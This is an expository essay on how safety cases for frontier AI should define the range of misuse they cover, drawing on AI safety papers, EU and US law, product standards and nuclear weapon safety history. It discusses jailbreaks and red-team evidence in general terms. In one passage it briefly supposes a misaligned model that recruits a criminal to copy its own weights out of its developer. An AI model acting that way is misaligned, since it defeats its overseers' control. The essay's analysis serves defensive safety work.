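# How to specify the range of foreseeable misuse an AI safety case must cover

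## Safety cases and why they must state which misuse they cover

A safety case is a document in which the organisation responsible for a system argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can use it safely enough under stated conditions. The practice comes from engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal start to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, railways, offshore platforms, cars and healthcare. Under the older method, a manufacturer showed that it had followed a set of design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because critics saw that a company could follow every rule without thinking through the safety of its own plant. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe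 until the developer persuades them otherwise.

Developers of the most capable AI models have started to borrow the method, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies. Typically the developer would write the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An internal team or an outside auditor would then review it, and a board or a regulator would decide.

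A safety case argues that a system is safe in a stated setting, or "for a given application in a given environment", in the words of the British defence standard quoted in the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*. Much of a reactor's environment is weather, wear and operator error, while a public chatbot's includes people who want to do harm and will try things the developer never thought of. The developer therefore has to state which of those people and methods the argument covers. The covered range is the set of misuse and abnormal conditions (such as a safeguard that someone has switched off) under which a safety case claims that risk stays acceptable.

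### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch each part for an invented model.

The scope sets out the conditions under which the case holds. It first describes the system, which in the sketch is a network of one trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. A second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The scope also includes assumptions about how much the model will improve. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. If the model improves beyond those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case. Finally, the scope lists exclusions, such as use in medical diagnosis.

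If a safety case excludes medical use, a hospital can read that the developer does not vouch for that use and stay away, but a similar exclusion will not deter someone planning a crime. Buhl and colleagues concede this in a footnote, where they remark that the case may need to explain how the developer will prevent out-of-scope uses.

Objectives define "safe enough" in terms a reviewer can check. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) a year. Arguments are the chain of claims leading from the test results up to that objective. Evidence supports the lowest claims in the chain, and includes material such as evaluation reports, expert consultations, and forecasts of how the model's abilities will grow.

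### Misuse, accident and malfunction

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended. A malfunction is a failure of the system to work as its developer or user intended, and it may lead to an accident. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions, and adds a third class for harms that come from the spread of AI through society.

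In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In what they call misalignment, the AI system does, and it knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. In a mistake, no one does. They give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

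A test result gives less assurance when someone is trying to cause harm. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to reduce risk drastically where there is no adversary. But an attacker, unlike a fault, looks for weak spots and can keep trying as long as time and money allow. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred, more or less at random. That rate might be tolerable for accidents, but an attacker willing to send several hundred requests would probably soon get one through.

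The classes also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. A more ordinary example is a filter that crashes for an hour and leaves the model open to anyone trying to misuse it at the time. A range that lists only the people who might misuse the system, and not the conditions in which they may find it, will leave out cases like this outage.

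Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate, despite efforts to join them. This complicates a case about misuse, which needs the vocabulary of hazards and acceptable risk from safety cases and the idea of a thinking adversary from security cases.

### Two arguments and the range each one needs

A developer can argue in two main ways that misuse risk is acceptable. The first, an inability argument, is that the model cannot give meaningful help with the harm "even absent any safeguards" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). That paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, works through the argument for cyberattacks, using risk models that each name a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well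 as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer turns each risk model into test tasks and measures whether the AI system raises the weaker actor to the level of the stronger one.

Goemans and colleagues keep the list short by starting with the easiest risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that an AI system that cannot help even with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is sensible but risky, because it assumes that what is easy for people is easy for the model. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at simpler ones.

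The range for an inability argument must therefore give the actor's starting skill, the tasks, the tools someone might attach to the model, and the period over which the model's abilities may grow. It need not estimate how hard anyone will work to get around the safeguards, because the argument assumes there are none. Goemans and colleagues accept that wholly new kinds of AI-enabled attack may be impossible to foresee, so they rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the case. They add that a developer who publishes a model openly cannot take it offline again, so a case for open release needs more foresight than a case for a hosted service.

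Inability arguments already fail for some models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those developers need the second argument, in which they concede that the model could help and claim that safeguards prevent it from doing so.

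Safeguards are measures that stop or slow misuse. The common ones are training the model to refuse, classifiers that scan requests and answers, identity checks, and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any request. A red team is a group the developer asks to attack the safeguards, to find and measure weaknesses before others do.

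No developer can credibly claim that its safeguards never fail. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate, and they cite one public exercise that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A developer can claim that evading its safeguards takes more effort than the attackers in the range will put in. The range for a safeguard argument therefore has to describe how much time, money, skill and access those attackers bring.

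*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) specifies the misuse it covers. It considers attempts by "novices", defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The red team must be at least as capable and as well supplied as these novices.

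That last condition ties the range directly to the evidence. The AI Security Institute stresses that a red team's failure to break in is useful evidence only if the team was capable and had good reason to try. Shah and colleagues would also give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. But if a developer has matched the team to an amateur with $30,000, even diligent testing yields little information about an organised group with a laboratory and paid staff.

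Clymer and colleagues explicitly claim in their case that the model raises risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular harm pathway, meaning one sequence of steps from the model's help to the harm. Their outline lists five pieces of evidence for the claim that the red team is good enough, but only one, an expert assessment of capability test results, for the claim that nobody else and no other route matters. The case is an illustration rather than a real submission, so this imbalance is not a serious fault. Still, if the second claim is wrong, the conclusion does not follow, even if everything below it in the argument is right.

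### A claim that someone can test

The claim that a model is "safe against misuse" doesn't specify how much time, money or inside knowledge an attacker might have, so a developer can't tell from it whom to hire for a red team or how long the team should work. If the team fails to misuse the model within a month, a critic can say that real attackers would take two. If the team succeeds with a large budget and inside knowledge, the developer can say that no one would go to such trouble. Neither can show that the other is wrong unless the claim specifies which attackers it covers.

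If the developer writes "safe against lone amateurs using the public interface for a year" and defines "amateur", a reviewer can test the claim. The reviewer then knows whom to recruit, how much to let them spend, what access to give them and when the claim expires.

The headline claim also doesn't cover a trained specialist, ten people who pool their accounts, an employee with internal access, or a thief who has taken the weights and runs the model without filters. The AI Security Institute's five-step process for testing safeguards likewise leaves protection against model theft to other documents. Some of these omissions may be sound. A specialist, for example, might learn nothing new from the model. But the developer has to argue that with evidence, and a reader who sees only the headline claim can't tell whether anyone has.

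### Too narrow and too wide

A safety case that covers too narrow a range of misuse can leave out most of the risk. Under the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ is already too high. Suppose a developer correctly shows that lone amateurs using its model contribute 10⁻⁸, but leaves out small organised groups, which contribute 10⁻⁶. The total is about ten times the limit, even though every claim about the amateurs is true. Because the evidence covers only part of the risk that the objective limits, the developer must either bound the rest or admit that the objective applies only within the range.

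Commercial pressure makes this mistake more likely. Buhl and colleagues observe that developers have an interest in a broad scope, because it lets them sell the system for more purposes. But developers also have an incentive to cover fewer groups of attackers, since their safeguards must defeat every group the case includes. The likely result is what safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues use the term to warn of a case that becomes a bureaucratic exercise and confirms a decision someone has already made.

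The opposite mistake is to set no limit on the range. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose system one by one, and no practical safeguard will hold against an attacker with unlimited time and money. If the range includes that attacker, every safety case fails, however careful the developer, and the decision-maker learns nothing from the verdict. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem in assessing severity: once a negligible chance of human extinction is included, the severity looks infinite and outweighs everything else. British safety regulation avoids this problem with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Clymer and colleagues worry that overcautious evaluations will be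 "crying wolf" and burden companies for no benefit.

When a harm has many routes, developers can partly avoid testing each one by using a stand-in task. They choose a task that is unusually easy, or unusually close to innocent work, so that anyone who cannot jailbreak the model for that task probably cannot do so for the others. This reduces the testing needed, and the safety case still covers the same range of misuse. The approach depends on the model being easier to jailbreak for the stand-in than for the other tasks, which needs evidence or at least expert judgement.

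If the range of misuse has no limit, reviewers will discover the mistake during the review, because no safety case can pass. A range that is too narrow can get through review, and the mistake can go unnoticed until somebody outside the range causes harm.

### The order of the task

Safety engineers begin by scoping the system and identifying its hazards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* likewise starts with a statement of requirements, which ideally includes the threat actors and the assumptions. For misuse, the writer first chooses a test of foreseeability, a rule for deciding what belongs in the range. Law and product standards supply one in the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and nuclear engineers use a comparable rule, the design basis, which is the set of conditions that a plant must withstand. The writer can then list the actors and their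 routes to harm, followed by the states in which those actors may find the system. Because attackers study a defence and change their methods, the writer next sets a bound on adaptation. Only then is the range definite enough to calculate a risk from. The writer then has to keep the range current while the model is in use, and have someone else review it.

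## Deciding what counts as foreseeable: law and standards

Product-safety law has long required manufacturers to plan for uses they don't intend but should expect, usually called "reasonably foreseeable misuse". "Misuse" is broader here than in most writing on AI safety because it includes mistakes and shortcuts by people who mean no harm. Whether it also includes crime depends on the text, and some texts leave this unclear.

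Three cases help show how the texts differ. Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant that ranks emergency patients by urgency and answers questions about drugs. A tired nurse types in the wrong patient's readings and accepts the ranking. A doctor knows that the instructions restrict the assistant to adult patients but uses it on children because the queue is long. A criminal gets hold of a login, bypasses the safeguards and gets help poisoning someone.

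### The EU AI Act

In EU law, the test for AI systems comes from Article 3(13) of the AI Act and Recital 65, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition is partly circular because it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. Recital 65 adds a little detail by referring to "readily predictable human behaviour", which the provider must judge in light of the characteristics and use of the particular system. The provider therefore can't rely on general assumptions about software users and has to ask how people behave with an assistant like this one in a crowded emergency ward.

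The definition matters mainly because Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk-management process. High-risk systems are, roughly, those with sensitive uses, such as emergency triage or recruitment, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products. The provider must evaluate the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

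The duty to act on misuse is less clear than the duty to assess it. Article 9(2)(d) requires risk-management measures for the risks of intended use, and Article 9(3) limits the whole process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Recital 65 does expect providers to mitigate foreseeable misuse, but it only encourages them to consider training the system specifically to do so. It also expects the instructions to warn of circumstances in which foreseeable misuse may lead to harm, which might prevent unintentional harm but would not stop someone who intends it.

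The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It leaves Articles 3(13) and 9 unchanged but postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI inside some regulated products, the Commission may limit Article 9 where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, and until it does, some manufacturers can't be sure which foreseeability test will apply to them.

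The amending regulation also adds a prohibition with a much more specific test. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the Act will ban certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Even if its provider never intended such output, a general image generator falls under the ban if the output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse when judging its safeguards. Recital 12 of the amending regulation extends this to foreseeable circumvention of the safeguards, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

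Under this test, the range clearly includes criminals who attack the safeguards, but Recital 12 counts only circumvention "without significant technical modification". Rewording a request until a filter misses it would probably count, while retraining an openly released model probably would not. The regulation doesn't define "significant", but it does set some limit on how much attacker effort counts, which Article 9 does not.

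### The draft European standard

Providers will look to standards for the detail that Article 9 lacks. *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) is a draft that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC prepared at the Commission's request. If it becomes a standard and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that it covers.

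Clause 6.2.2 of the draft treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as a separate item in risk identification. It comes after the clause on intended purpose and before the clauses on the system's characteristics, hazards and risk scenarios. This order is sensible because a provider who starts with hazards may think only of those that arise in proper use.

The draft's definition copies Article 3(13) almost word for word and adds two notes: foreseeable behaviour includes that of all types of relevant users, and misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". *AI Risk Management* defines a user as a person who interacts with the deployed system, and doesn't require that the person have permission. Under another note, cyber threats can be hazards. The notes therefore cover the doctor, whose misuse is intentional. They also make it hard to exclude the poisoner by definition, but they don't clearly include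 the poisoner, because an intentional act need not be a crime and the word "relevant" leaves room to argue that a provider need not consider criminals.

Even with a clear answer, the provider would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk, including under foreseeable misuse, but does not specify the level.

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment, a stage called enquiry, on 7 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 March 2027. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is open to public comment until 11 November 2026, but those comments may come too late to change the wording. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets the committee skip the formal vote after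 a positive enquiry and hold comments over to the next version. If the committee uses that measure here, the first edition could well keep the ambiguity about crime.

### Rules for general-purpose models

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model doesn't fall into that category merely because it is powerful. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". The Act defines that term to include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale. The foreseeability test therefore applies to the effects, regardless of who causes them or whether that person breaks the law.

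The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk. When signatories test a model, they must try at least as hard to draw out its abilities as the misuse actors in the scenario could.

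The signatory decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. If it includes only amateurs in a scenario, it also lowers the standard for its own tests. The Code clearly covers a group planning a chemical attack, but it probably doesn't cover a poisoner with one victim, or the nurse and the doctor, because the harm is too small to be systemic.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026, also sets a minimum scale of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model, such as expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical,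 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the statute clearly covers some criminal misuse.

The statute does not define "foreseeable". It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside that clause, however foreseeable it is. The statute also excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

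*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only deliberate misuse. Its second public draft, of January 2025, advises developers to anticipate misuse by describing who might attempt it and how the model could help them. The guidance therefore covers the poisoner but not the nurse or the doctor, who don't mean to cause harm.

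### The older product-safety standards

The AI Act took its vocabulary from standards for physical products. ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples include carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the "line of least resistance", and pressure to keep a machine running, none of which involves a wish to hurt anyone. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), still includes foreseeable misuse scenarios in hazard identification. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, equates such misuse in machinery law with "expected use".

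ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has much the same definition. The notes on all types of users and on intentional misuse in prEN 18228, the AI draft, closely resemble those in ISO 14971. In a hospital, the natural example of intentional misuse is a doctor who departs from the instructions for what seems a good reason. This medical background is a reason not to read too much into the word "intentional" in the AI draft.

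IEC 62366-1, on the usability of medical devices, makes a finer distinction between use error and abnormal use. A use error, such as the nurse's mistake, is an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Abnormal use, such as sabotage, is a conscious, intentional violation of normal use whose risks no further reasonable measure in the device's interface could control. The usability process may identify risks from abnormal use, but the manufacturer doesn't assess or reduce them as part of that process.

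What counts as abnormal use depends partly on the safeguards a manufacturer could reasonably have built. In the doctor's case, if the assistant could easily check a patient's age and refuse to rank a child, the manufacturer still has a reasonable control left, so the doctor's shortcut is not yet abnormal use. It may become abnormal use if the doctor enters a false age to get past the check. A manufacturer therefore can't move a misuse out of scope by leaving out an obvious safeguard.

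ISO 21448 deals with road vehicle functions that work as designed but are unsafe in some situations. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car is steering itself. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which other standards cover, and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". A driver who fools the attention monitor with a weight on the steering wheel is arguably committing feature abuse, even though a manufacturer could easily predict it.

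*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a paper by a CEN-CENELEC working group, limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to the results of "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". This includes deliberately ignoring the instructions, as long as the user acts in good faith. The paper classes unlawful use in bad faith as abuse, which manufacturers need not consider except in some areas, such as security. It is not binding, and it leaves each standards committee to decide whether to cover even lawful misuse.

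The last column of the table shows which texts settle whether a provider must plan for crime.

| Text | Careless user | User who ignores the instructions | Criminal who attacks the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Covered | Covered if predictable | Not settled |
| AI Act, Article 5, as amended by the European Parliament and Council | Covered for two kinds of material | Covered for two kinds of material | Covered for the same material, short of significant technical modification |
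| prEN 18228 (draft) | Covered | Covered if predictable | Not settled |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the harm is systemic | Only if the harm is systemic | Covered if the harm is systemic |
| SB 53 | Only for mass harm through listed conduct | Only for mass harm through listed conduct | Covered for help with weapons; for cyberattacks, only if the model acts unsupervised |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Outside | Outside, unless harm is the aim | Covered |
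| ISO 12100 and ISO 14971 | Covered | Covered if predictable | Not settled |
| IEC 62366-1 | Covered as use error | Covered until no reasonable interface control remains | Outside, once no reasonable interface control remains |
| ISO 21448 | Covered | Covered, short of clear and deliberate violation | Outside |
| *Basic elements* | Covered if the committee so decides | Covered if lawful and the committee so decides | Outside, except in areas such as security |

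### Does predictable behaviour include crime?

People who would leave crime out of foreseeable misuse can point to the kitchen knife. Its manufacturer can predict with near certainty that someone will use one of its knives to stab a person, yet few of us think it should design the knife to prevent this. The attacker chose to do the harm, and the criminal law deals with the attacker. Another worry is where the duty would end, since a manufacturer that must consider crime has to decide how skilled and determined a criminal to assume, and the product-safety standards give it little help.

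The structure of the AI Act somewhat supports this view. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, already requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. If Article 9 covered criminals too, one might expect to find them mentioned there.

Neither Article 3(13) nor Recital 65 of the Act limits predictable behaviour to lawful behaviour. The CEN-CENELEC working group had to add the word "lawful" to exclude crime. Its account of abuse covers use that a manufacturer could not anticipate, *or* use that the user knows to be unlawful, so a knowing crime counts as abuse even when it is easy to predict. That may be a defensible rule about who should bear responsibility, but it does not test whether the use is foreseeable.

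Article 15 doesn't fill the gap either. It addresses attempts to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, which may well include jailbreaks. But it doesn't cover a criminal who simply asks for help and gets it because the provider built no safeguard, since that person hasn't exploited a vulnerability or altered the outputs.

The amended Article 5 is the best evidence that "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can include crime. The definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act, and Article 5 now uses the term in a rule about material that is often criminal to produce. If the definition excluded unlawful acts, the term would have almost no effect in that rule. The amendment also weakens the argument from responsibility. Deployers (mostly organisations and professional users) break the law if they use a system to make such material, including by circumventing its safeguards, but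 the provider must still plan for foreseeable circumvention.

A provider's lawyer could reply that recital 12 spells out circumvention because the ordinary meaning of misuse doesn't include it. The lawyer could also argue that lawmakers wrote this rule for two especially grave kinds of material and didn't change Article 9 when they had the chance. Both replies have some merit, but the wider reading seems stronger, because it is hard to see how one defined term could include crime in Article 5 and exclude it in Article 9.

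The knife is also a poor comparison for a hosted AI service. A knife's manufacturer loses control of it once it is sold, and a blade that couldn't stab would be of little use in a kitchen. The provider of a hosted model can see requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. By the logic of IEC 62366-1, misuse is out of scope only when no further reasonable control remains, and the provider of a hosted model can usually try another. The comparison works better for a model that anyone can download. Recital 12 reflects this by allowing the release strategy, including open-source release, to be considered in deciding which corrective measures are reasonable.

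### Foreseeable by whom, when and with what knowledge

A method of misuse may be obvious to a specialist but not to anyone else. Neither Article 3(13) nor SB 53 specifies whose foresight counts. *Basic elements* refers to what people could anticipate from "common knowledge of the product", and advises standards writers to draw on past use of similar products, accident information and knowledge of common human behaviour.

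Common knowledge is too low a standard for an AI developer. If its red team found a universal jailbreak last week, the developer knows about it even though the public couldn't have predicted it. Recital 65 offers a better standard because it covers "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, which would include those found in the developer's own tests. A sensible reading would also include what a competent developer would have learned from its usage records and from published research on attacks, so that a developer couldn't narrow its duties by not checking these sources.

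What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Recital 65 describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's life, so a method of misuse that nobody imagined at release becomes foreseeable once someone reports it. A foreseeability judgement without a date is hard to review because the reviewer can't tell which reports the writer should have known about.

None of these texts attaches a probability to "foreseeable", and whether a misuse is foreseeable depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose one user in a million would try to get help with a poisoning. A hospital with 500 staff could reasonably expect never to see an attempt, but a public service with 100 million users should expect about 100. The provider should therefore ask what it can predict about all its users together, even if the typical user would never do it.

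### From the legal test to the covered range

For a safety case, these tests work best as a minimum. A writer who leaves out the gang that attacks the power grid because SB 53 appears not to cover it may satisfy California's regulators, but the harm still counts towards the case's limit on total risk. So does the harm from an attack left out because no reasonable safeguard would stop it. An exclusion lowers the case's credibility much less if the writer can show that people are very unlikely to attempt the misuse, or that the model would give them no real help. The writer should therefore record the reason for each exclusion, the evidence and the date.

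The legal texts also seldom specify how much skill, money or time to assume an attacker has, even where they clearly include criminals. The phrase "significant technical modification" is about as close as they come. Nuclear security and product-security certification have more exact ways to set such limits.

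## Limits for accidents: nuclear weapons and reactors

A nuclear bomb may burn, fall from an aircraft or end up under a broken power line, and an earthquake or flood may strike a reactor. Nobody arranges these events to defeat the safety measures, but engineers still have to decide which of them a safety demonstration must cover. US weapons designers first worked from particular accident conditions, then looked for designs whose safety depended as little as possible on predicting those conditions. Reactor regulators have mostly chosen a worst case for each kind of event and required the plant to withstand it.

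### Normal and abnormal environments

In the US weapons programme, an "environment" means the conditions around a weapon, such as heat, shock and stray electricity. Each design has a document called the stockpile-to-target sequence, which describes the conditions the weapon may be exposed to between storage and use. The armed services expect normal environments, and the weapon must remain fully reliable in them. In an abnormal environment, such as a fuel fire, they don't expect full reliability, but the weapon must remain safe.

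The U.S. Department of Energy's glossary entry *Abnormal Environment* gives this as the Defense Department's meaning. For the Energy Department's own operations, it defines the term as an environment that people don't expect to occur during work on nuclear explosives. The two definitions can conflict. Severe cold may be rare, but it is normal in the Defense Department's sense if a weapon has to work in it.

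That sense is more useful to a designer because it states what the weapon must do in each condition. In a normal environment, the weapon must work when the president orders its use and must not go off otherwise. In an abnormal environment, it only has to not go off, so the designer may let a fire ruin it. Ruining the weapon early turned out to be one of the best ways to keep it safe.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) sets four standards, each calling for "positive measures", which are features or procedures that prevent a specified event. One standard requires these measures against inadvertent arming, launch or release "in all normal and credible abnormal environments". A later directive (U.S. Department of Defense, 2013) kept that phrase, as did its July 2022 version. The Department has since reissued the standards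 to add cybersecurity.

Because the standard covers only "credible" abnormal environments, somebody has to judge which ones are credible. Another of the four standards has no such limit and requires measures to stop any weapon involved in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion. A separate standard covers deliberate, unauthorized arming or launch.

### The accidents of the 1960s

Early US bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which the crew usually inserted in flight. A crash might set off the conventional explosive, but it couldn't cause a nuclear explosion if the capsule was in a separate container. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon at the factory. This made weapons easier to maintain and let missiles carry them, but safety now depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators.

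In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. One came down by parachute with little damage. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* draws on a later memo by Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. Jones found that the breakup and the fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. A fall from a disintegrating aircraft closely resembles an intended drop, so acceleration and air pressure sensors can't easily distinguish the two.

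In December 1964 a B-58 bomber with five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill, Indiana, and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated, according to Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). Accidents at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 spread radioactive material, though none of the three accidents caused a nuclear explosion. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule accident.

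Wolfgang presents the safety criteria of 1968 as a reaction to the accidents, but Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that Carl Walske was already discussing new requirements with Sandia's engineers in 1967, before the Thule crash. Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on the Pentagon's behalf. The accidents had made safety a public issue, but Walske worried that a plausible misreading of an ambiguous number could cause political trouble.

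### One in a million of what?

Weapon requirements at the time typically limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and checks. They didn't specify whether the limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. Walske pointed out that if it applied per weapon, and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about one in 100, which no one in authority could accept.

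Sandia's engineers, however, had designed for one in a million *per accident*, with one weapon involved. According to Stevens, the discussion led to two limits, which Walske issued in a letter on 14 March 1968. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments, or one in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal environments. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, and they cover malfunctioning components, not deliberate attempts to detonate it.

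The strictness of the one-in-a-million limit depends on whether it applies to each accident or to a weapon's whole lifetime. Suppose a weapon has a one-in-1,000 chance of being in a serious accident during its life. Under a lifetime limit, it would pass if it detonated in one of every 1,000 accidents. Under a limit for each accident, it could detonate in only one of every million, which is a thousand times stricter. Weaver reports that before 1968 some agencies assumed the accident had happened, while others multiplied the chance of detonation by the probability of an accident. They could therefore disagree about whether the same weapon met the requirement.

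Walske could use the lifetime limit for normal environments to calculate a national figure, since 10,000 weapons at one in a billion each gives one in 100,000. The accident limit gives a total only if someone also estimates the number of accidents. The usual count of US nuclear weapon accidents is 32. If each had exposed one sealed weapon that just met the limit, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about three in 100,000, or three times the figure for normal environments. This calculation is only an illustration, because many early weapons had no capsule in place and some bombers carried several weapons.

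The limit should leave out how often bombers fly, because a designer can make a weapon safer in a crash but can't set the flight schedule. The armed services decide that, and ending the airborne alert probably reduced the number of exposures more than any switch did. If the limit combined crash safety with flight frequency, a designer could rely on a schedule that someone else could change.

The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (approved 5 August 2026) keeps both of Walske's numbers and both units. The limit now applies to each "credible" accident or exposure to abnormal environments, so when it applies also depends on a judgement about what is credible.

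### Why a list of accidents was not enough

The new limits were clear, but nobody knew how to show that a weapon met them. There had been too few accidents for useful statistics, and testing could not provide enough data. If a part fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, that chance falls to one half after 693 tests. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) accordingly gives about 700 tests without a failure as the number needed for 50% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand. This covers one safety subsystem in one set of conditions. By the same formula, showing a probability below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 693,000 tests, many of which would destroy the hardware.

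Analysts could try to calculate the probability of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to one. Military contractors used fault trees to claim probabilities of one in ten billion or less. Stevens, who ran Sandia's new nuclear safety department from 1968, distrusted these numbers because no data supported them. His staff tried a computer analysis on a hypothetical electric stove whose switches worked somewhat like those in a weapon. Even for the stove, the program suggested far more possible failure paths than anyone could examine.

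Designers had also misjudged how parts would behave in an accident. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, recalls that they had assumed that heat would open soldered joints, or that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. In Sandia's tests between 1969 and 1972, however, the plastic around circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity, so a fire could connect circuits that were separate in the design. After similar damage was found on a board from a new weapon, the W72, Sandia had production halted and the first few units recalled so that engineers could add fuses.

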